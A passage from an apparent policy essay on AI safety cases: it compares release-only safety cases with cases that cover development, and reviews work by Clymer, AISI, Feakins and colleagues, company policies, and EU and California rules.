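- Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report repeated the advice, although British defence authorities had considered risk cases and rejected them.
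- AISI researchers proposed separate cases for stages such as pretraining, which could hide problems that arise from the way the stages interact.
- The same researchers implied that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think they matter more as systems become more capable.

They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in nuclear power and aviation. If an AI safety case leaves out most of what those industries do, that record is weak evidence that it will work.

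This last point is hard to answer, but it is weaker than it seems because there is also little evidence that traditional safety cases work. AI developers also cannot fully meet the standard implied by the comparison with engines. Engineers can explain why a turbine blade will hold, but AI developers often cannot trace a model's behaviour to a decision they made in training, so testing the finished model may be the best evidence they have. This is a reason to doubt the resulting safety case, which should still cover the earlier decisions.

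The release-only version seems to be becoming standard. Researchers at AISI have built their templates from the parts Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, take their definitions from the same two early papers, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put safety cases into their policies. Each new document makes it a little harder to use a different definition.

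But OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 apply before a training run continues, which addresses part of the criticism within a year of its publication. Company practice can still change, then, but the laws seem more rigid. The code expects developers to assess risks during development, but the report justifying those risks is due when a model goes on the market, and California's reports also accompany a release. Several of the incidents in *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter 2026) happened during testing or internal use, before release.

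The AI Office could start to correct this in its first review of the code by asking signatories to make an argument before training continues as well as before sale. One signatory already does so.
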